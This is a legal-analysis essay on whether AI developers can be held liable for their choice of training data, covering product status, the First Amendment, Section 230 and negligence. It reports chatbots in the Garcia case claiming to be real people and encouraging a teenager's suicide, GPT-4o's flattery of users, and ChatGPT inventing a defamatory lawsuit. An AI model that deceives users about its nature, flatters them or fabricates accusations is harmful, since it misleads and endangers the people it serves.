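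Removing bad examples can even make the finished model more toxic. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of about a billion parameters trained on clean web text with others trained with varying amounts of 4chan, an abusive forum, mixed in. At first, the model with 10% 4chan was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a 100-point scale. After both had gone through the same training on preferred answers, the 4chan model was less toxic, scoring 27.45 against 38.86. The paper attributes this to a model that has seen plenty of abuse representing it more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress later. Nobody seems to have tested whether self-harm threads work the same way, but if they do, the filter in the invented case would make the finished chatbot more dangerous, and the claim would fail before anyone considered the costs.

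Adding good examples may be a stronger proposal than removing text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems and then gave them thousands of dilemmas, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable choice. On one set of questions, the ordinary model picked the unacceptable choice 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, with a filter that flagged 9.3% of the main training data, reduced this to 31%. Leaving that discussion in and adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. The benefit persisted after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

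The chatbot's developer would have had to cut injuries by more than half for the change to pass. The filter lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, a cut of less than a third, and the added examples lowered it to 9%, a cut of four fifths. If injuries fell in the same proportions and the changes cost the same, the filter would fail and the added examples would pass. Both are large assumptions, since answering a multiple-choice dilemma is very different from months of conversation with a distressed teenager. The added examples also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points. Rather than that average, a defendant would show the jury the fall from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, which occurred in the version that used the examples throughout training.

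The evidence on smaller, later datasets is mixed too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that predicts which conversations will make a model behave worse. On 1,000 ordinary chat examples, it did as well as or better than every other method on all four models tested, while deleting half the examples at random was the worst option on three of them. Without the random deletion as a control, a defendant could say that any improvement came from training on less data. But in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), models trained on AI-written examples still behaved badly after researchers had removed the harmful actions from the data. The problem seemed to be spread throughout the dataset and to depend partly on which model had written it. A plaintiff challenging such a dataset would do better to propose a different one than a filtered version.

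### The defence that nobody can point to the flaw

According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), developers may also argue that design-defect law does not fit language models at all, because no particular output is linked to any particular piece of programming. This argument could come up in the twelve cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026.

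The factual premise is largely right. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that a model can produce harmful text without having trained on any one problematic document. A search for the forum thread that caused a reply may find nothing, because the reply drew on thousands of documents or on none in particular.

A plaintiff can show that a safer dataset was available without explaining how the data affects the model's behavior, because the risk-utility test compares two designs. A court can likewise compare deaths in two versions of a car without knowing which weld would have failed. If a developer trains the same model twice, changing only the data, and the second model encourages self-harm half as often, the change in data caused the reduction, even if nobody can explain how. Whether that change would have protected a particular teenager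 is a separate question of causation.

The comparison has weaknesses. Two training runs on identical data can differ by chance, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat theirs to measure how much. Li and colleagues trained each version twice, which is better but still a small sample. The comparison also requires training a second model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that such work is too expensive for most academic and nonprofit groups, while the companies that could afford it keep their methods secret.

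Plaintiffs may not have to pay to test a safer dataset themselves. A commercial developer that tests data mixtures on small models, as the Olmo 3 team did, will have records of the versions it rejected. A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can ask for those records in discovery. An internal trial in which a safer mixture scored two points lower on a coding test would be stronger evidence than an outside expert's opinion.

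### Retraining, fine-tuning or an output filter

The extra cost of using a safer dataset is often just the cost of filtering the data and doing any testing needed to get the filter right. The plaintiff's complaint is that the developer should have chosen other data before training, when it was going to pay for one training run anyway. The cost of a second full run counts only if the developer could not have known of the danger until it tested the finished model. Developers will probably present the cost of a full run as the cost of the plaintiff's alternative regardless. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, and leading commercial models cost vastly more.

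Filtering is also becoming harder to dismiss as infeasible. Fortune reports that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of a model it released openly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal details from a new model's data, and says future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". A company that has announced such a filter can still argue about its timing and side effects, but will struggle to argue that building one is infeasible.

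A plaintiff can avoid much of the dispute by proposing a change later in training. When Tice and colleagues left the main training alone and added their good examples in a short extra stage at the end, the finished assistant chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran throughout. The extra stage used a billion tokens (word fragments), compared with 550 billion for everything before it. This kind of fine-tuning is still a choice of data, so the plaintiff can still base the claim on the dataset while proposing a change that costs a small fraction as much. However, the improvement may not last. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that safety fine-tuning often hides an ability without removing it.

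An output filter, a separate program that checks each reply before the user sees it, needs no retraining. It is also the easiest alternative to prove. An expert can run it on the company's stored conversations and count how many harmful replies it would have stopped and how many harmless ones it would have blocked. People who set out to defeat such filters often succeed, but a lonely teenager talking to a companion chatbot isn't trying to defeat one. The filter is probably the best alternative to plead for that product, so anyone hoping that courts will scrutinise training data may find that the strongest cases don't require it.

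A good output filter can even undermine the claim about data. Suppose the developer had installed one that cut injuries from 40 to 15. Only $4.5 million of harm would remain, so the $6 million data filter would fail the test even if it prevented every remaining injury. This argument doesn't help a developer that installed neither filter much, because the jury compares the proposed change with the product the company actually sold.

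A plaintiff does better to challenge the training data when an output filter could not have prevented the harm. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can run the model without the filter. By contrast, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. They could still use that knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt, as a web search might do. With the mole app, a filter could catch missed cancers only by identifying cancerous moles more accurately than the app does. The natural alternative there is to train the app on more photographs of dark skin, and the plaintiff has to show that the firm could have obtained them at a reasonable price and that an app trained on them would have caught more cancers.

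## Whether a model's training content is a product or protected speech

A plaintiff who finds a safer dataset can still lose if the court decides that words caused the harm. American courts have long refused to apply product liability to the ideas in books, films and games, and developers argue that a chatbot's replies deserve the same treatment. A language model's training data is hard to classify because most of it is writing, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution normally protects, but developers use it as raw material and their customers never read it.

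### A mushroom guide and a flight chart

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had judged safe using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They sued the American publisher and lost in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The judges accepted that a book's paper and binding are a product but held that its ideas are not. They worried that people facing liability without fault would keep their theories to themselves. The negligence claim also failed, because the judges held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts.

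The plaintiffs had cited a group of cases against Jeppesen, a company that makes charts for pilots. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same appeals court had upheld a verdict against Jeppesen after a cargo plane flew into a mountain in Alaska. The federal government had designed the landing approach and published it as text, which Jeppesen had turned into a chart. Jeppesen argued that it had reproduced the procedure accurately and that any mistake was the government's. The court held that Jeppesen could still be liable, because it had sold a chart it had made and the error in the government's data made that chart defective.

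The judges in *Winter* distinguished products from expression by comparing a chart to a compass. Both are technical tools, while a book about how to use a compass is thought and expression. The judges suggested that software might also count as a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

*Brocklesby* is probably the most useful precedent for a plaintiff whose complaint is about data, because the company that built a tool from the data was held liable for an error someone else had made. A developer that trains on Common Crawl could expect a court to respond similarly if it blamed the people who wrote the web pages. The case fits the mole app especially well because users consult the app for a correct reading, much as pilots consult a chart for a correct altitude, and neither group is looking for opinions.

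The comparison to an aeronautical chart fits the companion chatbot badly. A wrong altitude is wrong for every pilot, and someone can check it against the mountain. People object to a forum thread that encourages self-harm because of its message, not because it measures something incorrectly, so the claim is much closer to the one about the mushroom guide.

### What Garcia alleged

Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies is the best-known attempt to avoid *Winter* in a chatbot case. The facts below are her allegations, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised them in its May 2025 order.

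Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the Character.AI app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He mostly talked to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. The chatbots wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", showed the moving dots that appear when a person is typing, and often insisted they were real people. One he used presented itself as a licensed therapist.

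Within a couple of months he was addicted to the app. He spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen that he could come home to her right away. The chatbot encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

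Garcia's complaint also pleaded the theory that a dataset can be a design defect. It alleged that the company had trained its model on material well known to be toxic and sexually explicit, and it invoked "garbage in, garbage out", a programmers' saying that bad inputs produce bad outputs.

### What the judge decided about the product

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment barred every claim. On the first argument, Judge Anne Conway noted that courts generally do not classify ideas, images or words as products. Other judges had rejected product claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and over a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing. Courts had disagreed about social media. One California court thought Facebook was more like a service, while another allowed claims over particular functions of social media platforms.

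In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a Florida case about a car crash, the injured person said that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not any ideas it conveyed.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida then sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. Her complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content. Her complaints about design were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", so she treated the app as a product for claims about its defects but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

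The choice of training data is in neither group. The judge mentioned training data in the background facts, noting that an earlier Google model had learned from human dialogue and stories. It came up again in the unjust enrichment claim, which alleged that the defendants had unfairly profited from Sewell's own data. She let that claim continue, though not on the theory that Google had benefited from access to models trained on users' data. She had not decided whether training a chatbot on toxic material is a design defect when the settlement ended the case.

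The judge's conclusion on product status refers to the app, but some accounts of the ruling extend it to the company's language model. Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represented Garcia, describes the ruling as establishing that the model is a product. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), an opinion piece by the lawyer Lena Kempe, gives the same interpretation. The ruling's wording partly explains this reading. The judge used the name "Character A.I." for the model in one place and the app in another, and when she allowed claims against Google to continue, she treated the model's human-like nature as the alleged defect. The distinction matters here because training data shapes the model's parameters and has little to do with app features such as age checks or a reporting button.

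Plaintiffs' best argument starts from the judge's decision to treat human mannerisms as part of the design. A strict division between design and content would make "uhm" content, since it is a word on a screen. She described the mannerisms as programmed, but a language model gets such habits largely from the examples it learned from and from written instructions that the company supplies. If giving a chatbot a stutter is a design choice, choosing the conversations from which it learns to stutter looks like one too. A plaintiff could extend this argument to a habit of agreeing with everything the user says or of pleading with the user not to leave, but it would be harder to extend it to a remark about death.

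### Whether the line can hold

In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction between app and content "completely nonsensical". He argues that a company expresses itself through its app's design, so the First Amendment should protect design choices too. He also argues that nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does, so the distinction fails. Finally, he argues that courts may lack the power to order the fixes plaintiffs want, such as age checks. That objection is weaker now because the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

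Goldman overstates the point about apps in general. An app that distracts a driver by flashing at the wrong moment is dangerous regardless of the message on the screen, and a court can find it dangerous without judging the message. But he is close to right about a chatbot's training data. A plaintiff can hardly explain what was wrong with the self-harm threads without describing their content, or how they affected the chatbot without quoting its replies. If the test is whether the harm depended on the meaning of words, most claims about a chatbot's dataset will count as claims about content.

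But that test may be too strict. A chatbot that tells a child it is a real person does harm through the meaning of its words, but the judge let Garcia proceed with a claim that this was deceptive. The judge also counted the chatbot's human mannerisms as design, though they too affect users partly through meaning.

### Choosing data as editing

The judge allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, as the Supreme Court once allowed a beer seller to assert its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why the comparison held. Her ruling left the question open, although Tech Justice Law summarises it as holding that the First Amendment does not apply.

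She relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a company expresses itself when it compiles other people's speech into its own product, and that a government needs a special justification for interfering. The majority did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to what users do online and apply none of the platform's own standards.

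Developers could use the majority's reasoning to defend their choice of data. They too gather other people's writing, leave much of it out, and use the rest to make something that produces text. A firm that excludes a racist forum because it doesn't want its model to produce similar text has made the kind of decision a newspaper editor makes. A plaintiff who demands a different dataset wants different replies, so a court that awards damages over the dataset is penalising the model's output. The fact that the data is only an input does little to help the plaintiff, since the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink in 1983 because of the burden it placed on newspapers.

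Plaintiffs can answer that choosing data is mostly engineering. Unlike an anthology's readers, a model's users don't see the selection. Removing duplicates conveys no message. The Olmo 3 team chose its mix of web topics using a statistical procedure that predicted test scores, and it would be strange to describe the result as the team's opinion about science or software. Liability for training a companion chatbot on self-harm threads would also leave everybody free to write, publish and read those threads.

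Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody* is a better guide than either argument in full, because she looked at how much of the choice a person had made. She thought an algorithm written to remove posts supporting a particular position carries out a person's expressive choice. She was less sure about one that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also doubted whether a platform's owners express anything when they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it decide what is hateful. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida thought Character.AI's output was more like the last two examples. Goldman objects that a concurrence isn't the law, and that words strung together are plainly speech, whoever the speaker is. He also faults the judge for ignoring *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which another court relied partly on the First Amendment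 to reject claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive.

Under Barrett's reasoning, whether curating training data counts as expression depends on how the firm does it. A written rule excluding threads that encourage self-harm would be close to a human editorial decision. A program that chooses how to treat each document, as in *DataOrchestra*, resembles Barrett's example of an AI tool left to decide what is hateful. A firm that trained on a forum's posts without reviewing them will struggle to say what it was expressing.

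Training on human ratings could have a weak or a strong claim to protection as speech, depending on how the ratings are produced. Suppose a firm trains its chatbot to give whatever answers its users approve of, and users approve of flattery. This closely resembles an algorithm that gives people what they seem to want, and it is probably the weakest candidate for protection in the training process. If the firm instead pays raters to apply a detailed written guide to tone and values, the guide looks much more like a magazine's house style. A plaintiff would therefore rather sue over training on user approval than over the guide, which a developer would prefer to defend.

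A developer may still be liable even if a court accepts that its data choices are speech. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts rejected the free speech defence of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, mostly by text message, and upheld her conviction. Defamation law also allows liability for speech, and since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) states have been free to hold publishers liable for defaming private individuals as long as they require some fault. A court that regarded a dataset as partly expressive could take the same approach, refusing strict liability but allowing a negligence claim. *Winter* would be an obstacle, but the publisher in that case had neither written nor edited the book, while a chatbot's developer builds the system that produces the words.

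Whether training content is a product or speech should matter little for a tool like the mole app. The app is trained on photographs to classify moles, and a wrong classification is a malfunction even though the app reports it in words. A plaintiff suing over the companion chatbot would do better to describe the data's effect as conduct, such as continuing a romantic role-play with a child who has mentioned suicide, than as a bad set of ideas.

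At the end of 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and exposes its trade secrets. The case is about disclosure, so a ruling for either side would not determine whether choosing training data is itself a form of expression.

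### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online companies another defence. It bars courts from treating them as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why people usually cannot sue a social network over another user's post. A developer could argue that its model only passes on what people wrote on the web. This argument might work where a chatbot repeats a source word for word, but it is much weaker where the model composes a new reply, because the statute does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content.

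Developers' defences can also conflict. To claim First Amendment protection as editors, they have to say that their selection of data is their own expression, but to claim Section 230 protection they have to say that the information is somebody else's. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a suit over a ten-year-old's death, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned from *Moody* that if TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, Section 230 did not cover them. Goldman suggests that relying on users' right to listen let the defendants in *Garcia* avoid saying who, if anyone, was publishing. The judge in *Garcia* did not rule on Section 230, though Kempe, writing for Bloomberg Law, thinks that calling an AI system a product could weaken the Section 230 defence in later cases.

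### The ChatGPT cases

The coordinated California litigation against OpenAI could take these questions further than *Garcia* did. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco County Superior Court coordinated twelve suits from four counties as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had asked for coordination, and OpenAI supported the request. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, opposed it. The judge paused the cases until a coordination trial judge was assigned and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. His order concerned case management and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its replies are speech.

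The original petition covered eight of the suits, all about GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used when the harm occurred. Five of the eight concern deaths. All eight claim strict product liability and negligence for both the design and the lack of warnings. Four also allege that OpenAI violated California's law against encouraging suicide, a claim that would make *Carter* directly relevant.

The plaintiffs' lawyers listed features they say made users dependent: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability, a push to keep conversations going, and "heightened sycophancy" (a tendency to flatter and agree). They did not list the choice of training data or the use of ratings. Daily Journal quotes the Raine family's lawyer calling the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", wording broad enough to include both. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused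 the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Sycophancy would be a natural basis for a claim about training data. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. A plaintiff harmed by that version could identify the ratings, the decision to use them and the alternative of training without them. Someone harmed by a different version would first have to show that similar ratings affected it.

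Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused in April to pause a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide while a related state case over his mother's killing proceeded. That decision concerned only which court should act. The more direct test may come in Florida, where OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting at Florida State University. Law360 reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT is a product and also argues that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information. This second argument resembles the reasoning in *Winter*, and it is stronger for a chatbot that supplied facts than for one that pretended to be in love. One victim's widow replies that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech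 Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### The suits by state governments

Eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not.

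This approach avoids much of the difficulty in *Garcia*. A state that proves a company misled consumers about safety doesn't have to prove that a chatbot is a product, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But the training data matters to such a claim mainly if it shows that the company knew its assurances were false, or if the company made promises about the data itself.

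*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the states' allegation that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and helping people plan attacks. OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups go beyond those of many competitors. In Bernard and Hendrix's account, the states use sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate people and make them dependent. A claim about ratings would need to be more specific: that OpenAI chose or used them in a way that taught the model to flatter.

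The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's information without proper consent, as does a proposed class action filed in federal court the day before. These privacy claims concern whose data the company took, and they would be just as strong if the data had made ChatGPT safer.

Florida had sued in June with a wider range of claims. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten, including strict liability, negligence, and deception, so a Florida state court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. California's suit, filed in November, relies on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes July's cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in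 a flawed environment without proper oversight.

Evidence about user ratings may emerge before any court rules on a theory based on them. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the investigators want details of ChatGPT's sycophancy and records of how OpenAI keeps users engaged. If those records show that staff knew users were rating flattery highly and trained on the ratings anyway, a plaintiff could plead the choice of data as a specific decision by identifiable people.

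## Reasonable care in choosing data

Any OpenAI records showing that staff knew users were rewarding flattery would be most useful in a negligence claim, which depends on what the developer did and knew. A court can find that a firm was careless with data, as it can find that an electrician was careless with wiring, without deciding whether a dataset is part of a product's design.

Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tallied the claims in 29 lawsuits against generative AI companies and found negligence among the seven most common. They suggest, for example, that a developer could be sued for not taking reasonable care to keep other firms' trade secrets out of its dataset. Both authors worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which faces the same risk because it makes Olmo 3.

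### Whether the developer owes a duty

The defendants in *Garcia* argued that they owed Sewell Setzer no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed in part. Under Florida law, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody and control of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia, Setzer's mother, conceded that the company never had physical custody of him. She argued that its control over the app was enough, but the judge noted that she cited no authority for this.

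The judge found a duty on a different ground. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must reduce the risk or ensure sufficient precautions against it. A later Florida decision added that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Garcia made many allegations that the defendants knew the app was dangerous. Taking these as true, the judge reasoned that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

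Her reasoning fits a complaint about training data, though she was not considering training data specifically. A developer has more control over its dataset than over what users type after release, and choosing better data is one way to reduce the risk.

Other courts may be less receptive. The judges in *Winter* held that a publisher had no duty to check the facts in its mushroom guide, and developers will compare themselves to that publisher. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in one of the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. The plaintiff can cite *Garcia*, but one federal trial judge's ruling does not bind another judge, and a stranger's crime is harder to foresee than a lonely teenager's attachment to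 a chatbot.

### The Hand formula

If the developer owed a duty, the plaintiff must show that it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known way of deciding this comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk with a cargo of flour, and the man who should have been on board had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of an accident, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

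$$B < P \times L$$

The court held the barge's owner partly to blame.

Suppose the firm that makes the mole app could pay doctors $200,000 to audit its labels before release. A serious labeling error, such as the misaligned spreadsheet, would cause $20 million of harm. If the chance of such an error is 1%, the expected harm equals the cost of the audit. At 2%, the expected harm is $400,000, and skipping the audit is negligent. At 0.5%, it is $100,000, and the firm can reasonably skip the audit.

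When judging negligence, courts use the probability that a reasonable firm would have estimated beforehand. A firm that reasonably put the risk at 0.5% was not negligent, even if the spreadsheet turned out to be misaligned and patients died. A court that treated the error as a manufacturing defect would still hold the firm liable.

The example assumes that the audit would catch every serious error. If it would catch only half of them, it would reduce a 2% risk to 1% and save $200,000 of expected harm, which is exactly what it costs. Expected harm also grows with the number of users. If ten times as many people used the app, the harm would be $200 million, and even a 0.5% risk would mean $1 million of expected harm. The audit would still cost $200,000 because the dataset would be no larger. A developer with millions of users therefore has to check its data more thoroughly than a developer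 with a few hundred.

The firm may not know whether the risk is 2% or 0.5%. Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely, and a $10,000 check on a sample of labels would reveal which is right. Doing nothing leaves an average expected harm of $250,000, and ordering the full audit without checking costs $200,000. Checking the sample first costs $160,000 on average. That includes $10,000 for the sample and an even chance of either paying $200,000 for the audit or accepting $100,000 of expected harm. A developer who argues that it didn't know its labels were bad may therefore be admitting that it skipped the cheapest precaution available.

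Jurors seldom see the formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and lawyers argue in words about the probability, the harm and the cost.

### Evidence of care

What other developers do is evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done, but it isn't conclusive, as Hand explained in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an affordable precaution.

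Customs in data curation are hard to use as evidence of reasonable care because developers adopted many of them to improve performance. Nearly all developers remove duplicates and spam, but failing to do so does not suggest that a firm was careless about self-harm. Filtering out text about biological weapons is clearly a safety measure, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both described doing it. Two companies are too few to establish a custom, but after *The T.J. Hooper* a plaintiff may only need to show that the precaution was available and worth its cost.

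Documentation can help either side. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al.), which first circulated in 2018, proposed that every dataset come with a written account of why it was made, what it contains, how it was collected and what it is suitable for. Suppose the mole firm wrote one and recorded that 3% of its photographs showed dark skin. The document would show that the firm had checked its data, but also that it knew about the gap and released the app anyway.

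The same is true of an audit, so a firm worried about liability has a reason not to commission one. Negligence law reduces this incentive by holding firms responsible for what they should have known as well as what they did know. In federal court, if a developer retrains its model on cleaner data after an injury, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the plaintiff from using the retraining to prove negligence or a defect. The plaintiff can use it to prove that the change was feasible, if the developer disputes that.

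Internal warnings can be very damaging because they show that the developer knew the risk was higher than it now admits. According to Garcia, Google refused in 2021 to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot built by the future founders of Character Technologies, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words. The court order traces their wording to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. The paper also urged developers to curate and document their datasets carefully rather than take in everything on the web, so a plaintiff could cite it as a warning about data too. An engineer's email about particular self-harm threads would be much stronger evidence than a general paper.

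Published standards are less useful so far. The US standards agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and describes how to manage risks without specifying which data to use. A plaintiff could use it to argue that a firm had no process for checking its data, but it would do little to help prove that the firm chose the wrong forum posts.

### When breaking a statute proves negligence

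A plaintiff can sometimes prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a statute, without weighing costs and risks. Most states treat an unexcused violation as negligence in itself ("negligence per se") if legislators passed the statute to prevent that type of accident and protect people like the plaintiff. Some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence, and in California it creates a presumption that the defendant can rebut. The plaintiff still has to prove that the violation caused the harm.

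The statutory purpose requirement will defeat many claims based on data laws. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had broken a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and waves washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The plaintiff lost because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading among the animals. Similarly, if a companion chatbot encourages self-harm, the developer's failure to publish a legally required summary of its training data is unlikely to prove negligence. A law requiring developers to check medical labels for errors would give much better support to a claim over the mole app.

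Garcia relied on a Florida law that makes it a crime to intentionally simulate sexual activity live online for a viewer the person knows, or should know, is under 16. The defendants replied that her complaint described no simulated sexual activity. The judge found both sides' arguments on this conclusory and let the claim continue. The claim concerns the chatbot's messages, so the alleged choice to train on sexually explicit material would matter mainly as evidence that the company should have expected such messages.

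Obeying a statute does not prove that a developer took reasonable care. A court can treat the statute's requirements as a minimum and find that a reasonable developer would have done more.

### What *Walters* decided

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the judge ruled on the developer's precautions after both sides had gathered evidence. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, had sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial because the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide.

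*Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, sets out the facts. The journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it could not read online documents. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually invented a lawsuit accusing Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl knew within an hour and a half that the output was false.

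To win, Walters had to show at least ordinary negligence, which courts in defamation cases measure against what a reasonable publisher would have done. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that no prudent person would "unleash a system on the public" if it invented false statements about people. The judge replied that on this argument OpenAI could not operate ChatGPT without being liable for every mistake, "no matter the care it took", which would be strict liability. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less.

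Training data came up only in general terms, as evidence in OpenAI's favor. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) quotes its expert, Jules White, who said the company had gone to great lengths to reduce invented answers, for example by training on "enormous amounts of data" and fine-tuning with human feedback. Walters did not try to rebut this testimony. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes the judge's finding that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, which cited its "industry-leading efforts" to align ChatGPT's output with users' intent and its repeated warnings.

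White's first example is weak evidence of care, since a firm can collect an enormous amount of data carelessly. Human feedback is better evidence, but its value depends on whether the raters checked facts or preferred answers that sounded confident. Walters could have asked for the raters' instructions and hired an expert to criticize those instructions.

A claim about instructions to raters would also avoid the judge's main objection. Walters challenged the decision to release a chatbot that makes mistakes, so no amount of care would have satisfied him. A plaintiff who argues that OpenAI should have told raters to mark down confident guesses leaves the company free to operate ChatGPT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that common training and testing methods reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The paper came out after the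 ruling, but a later plaintiff could use it as a starting point.

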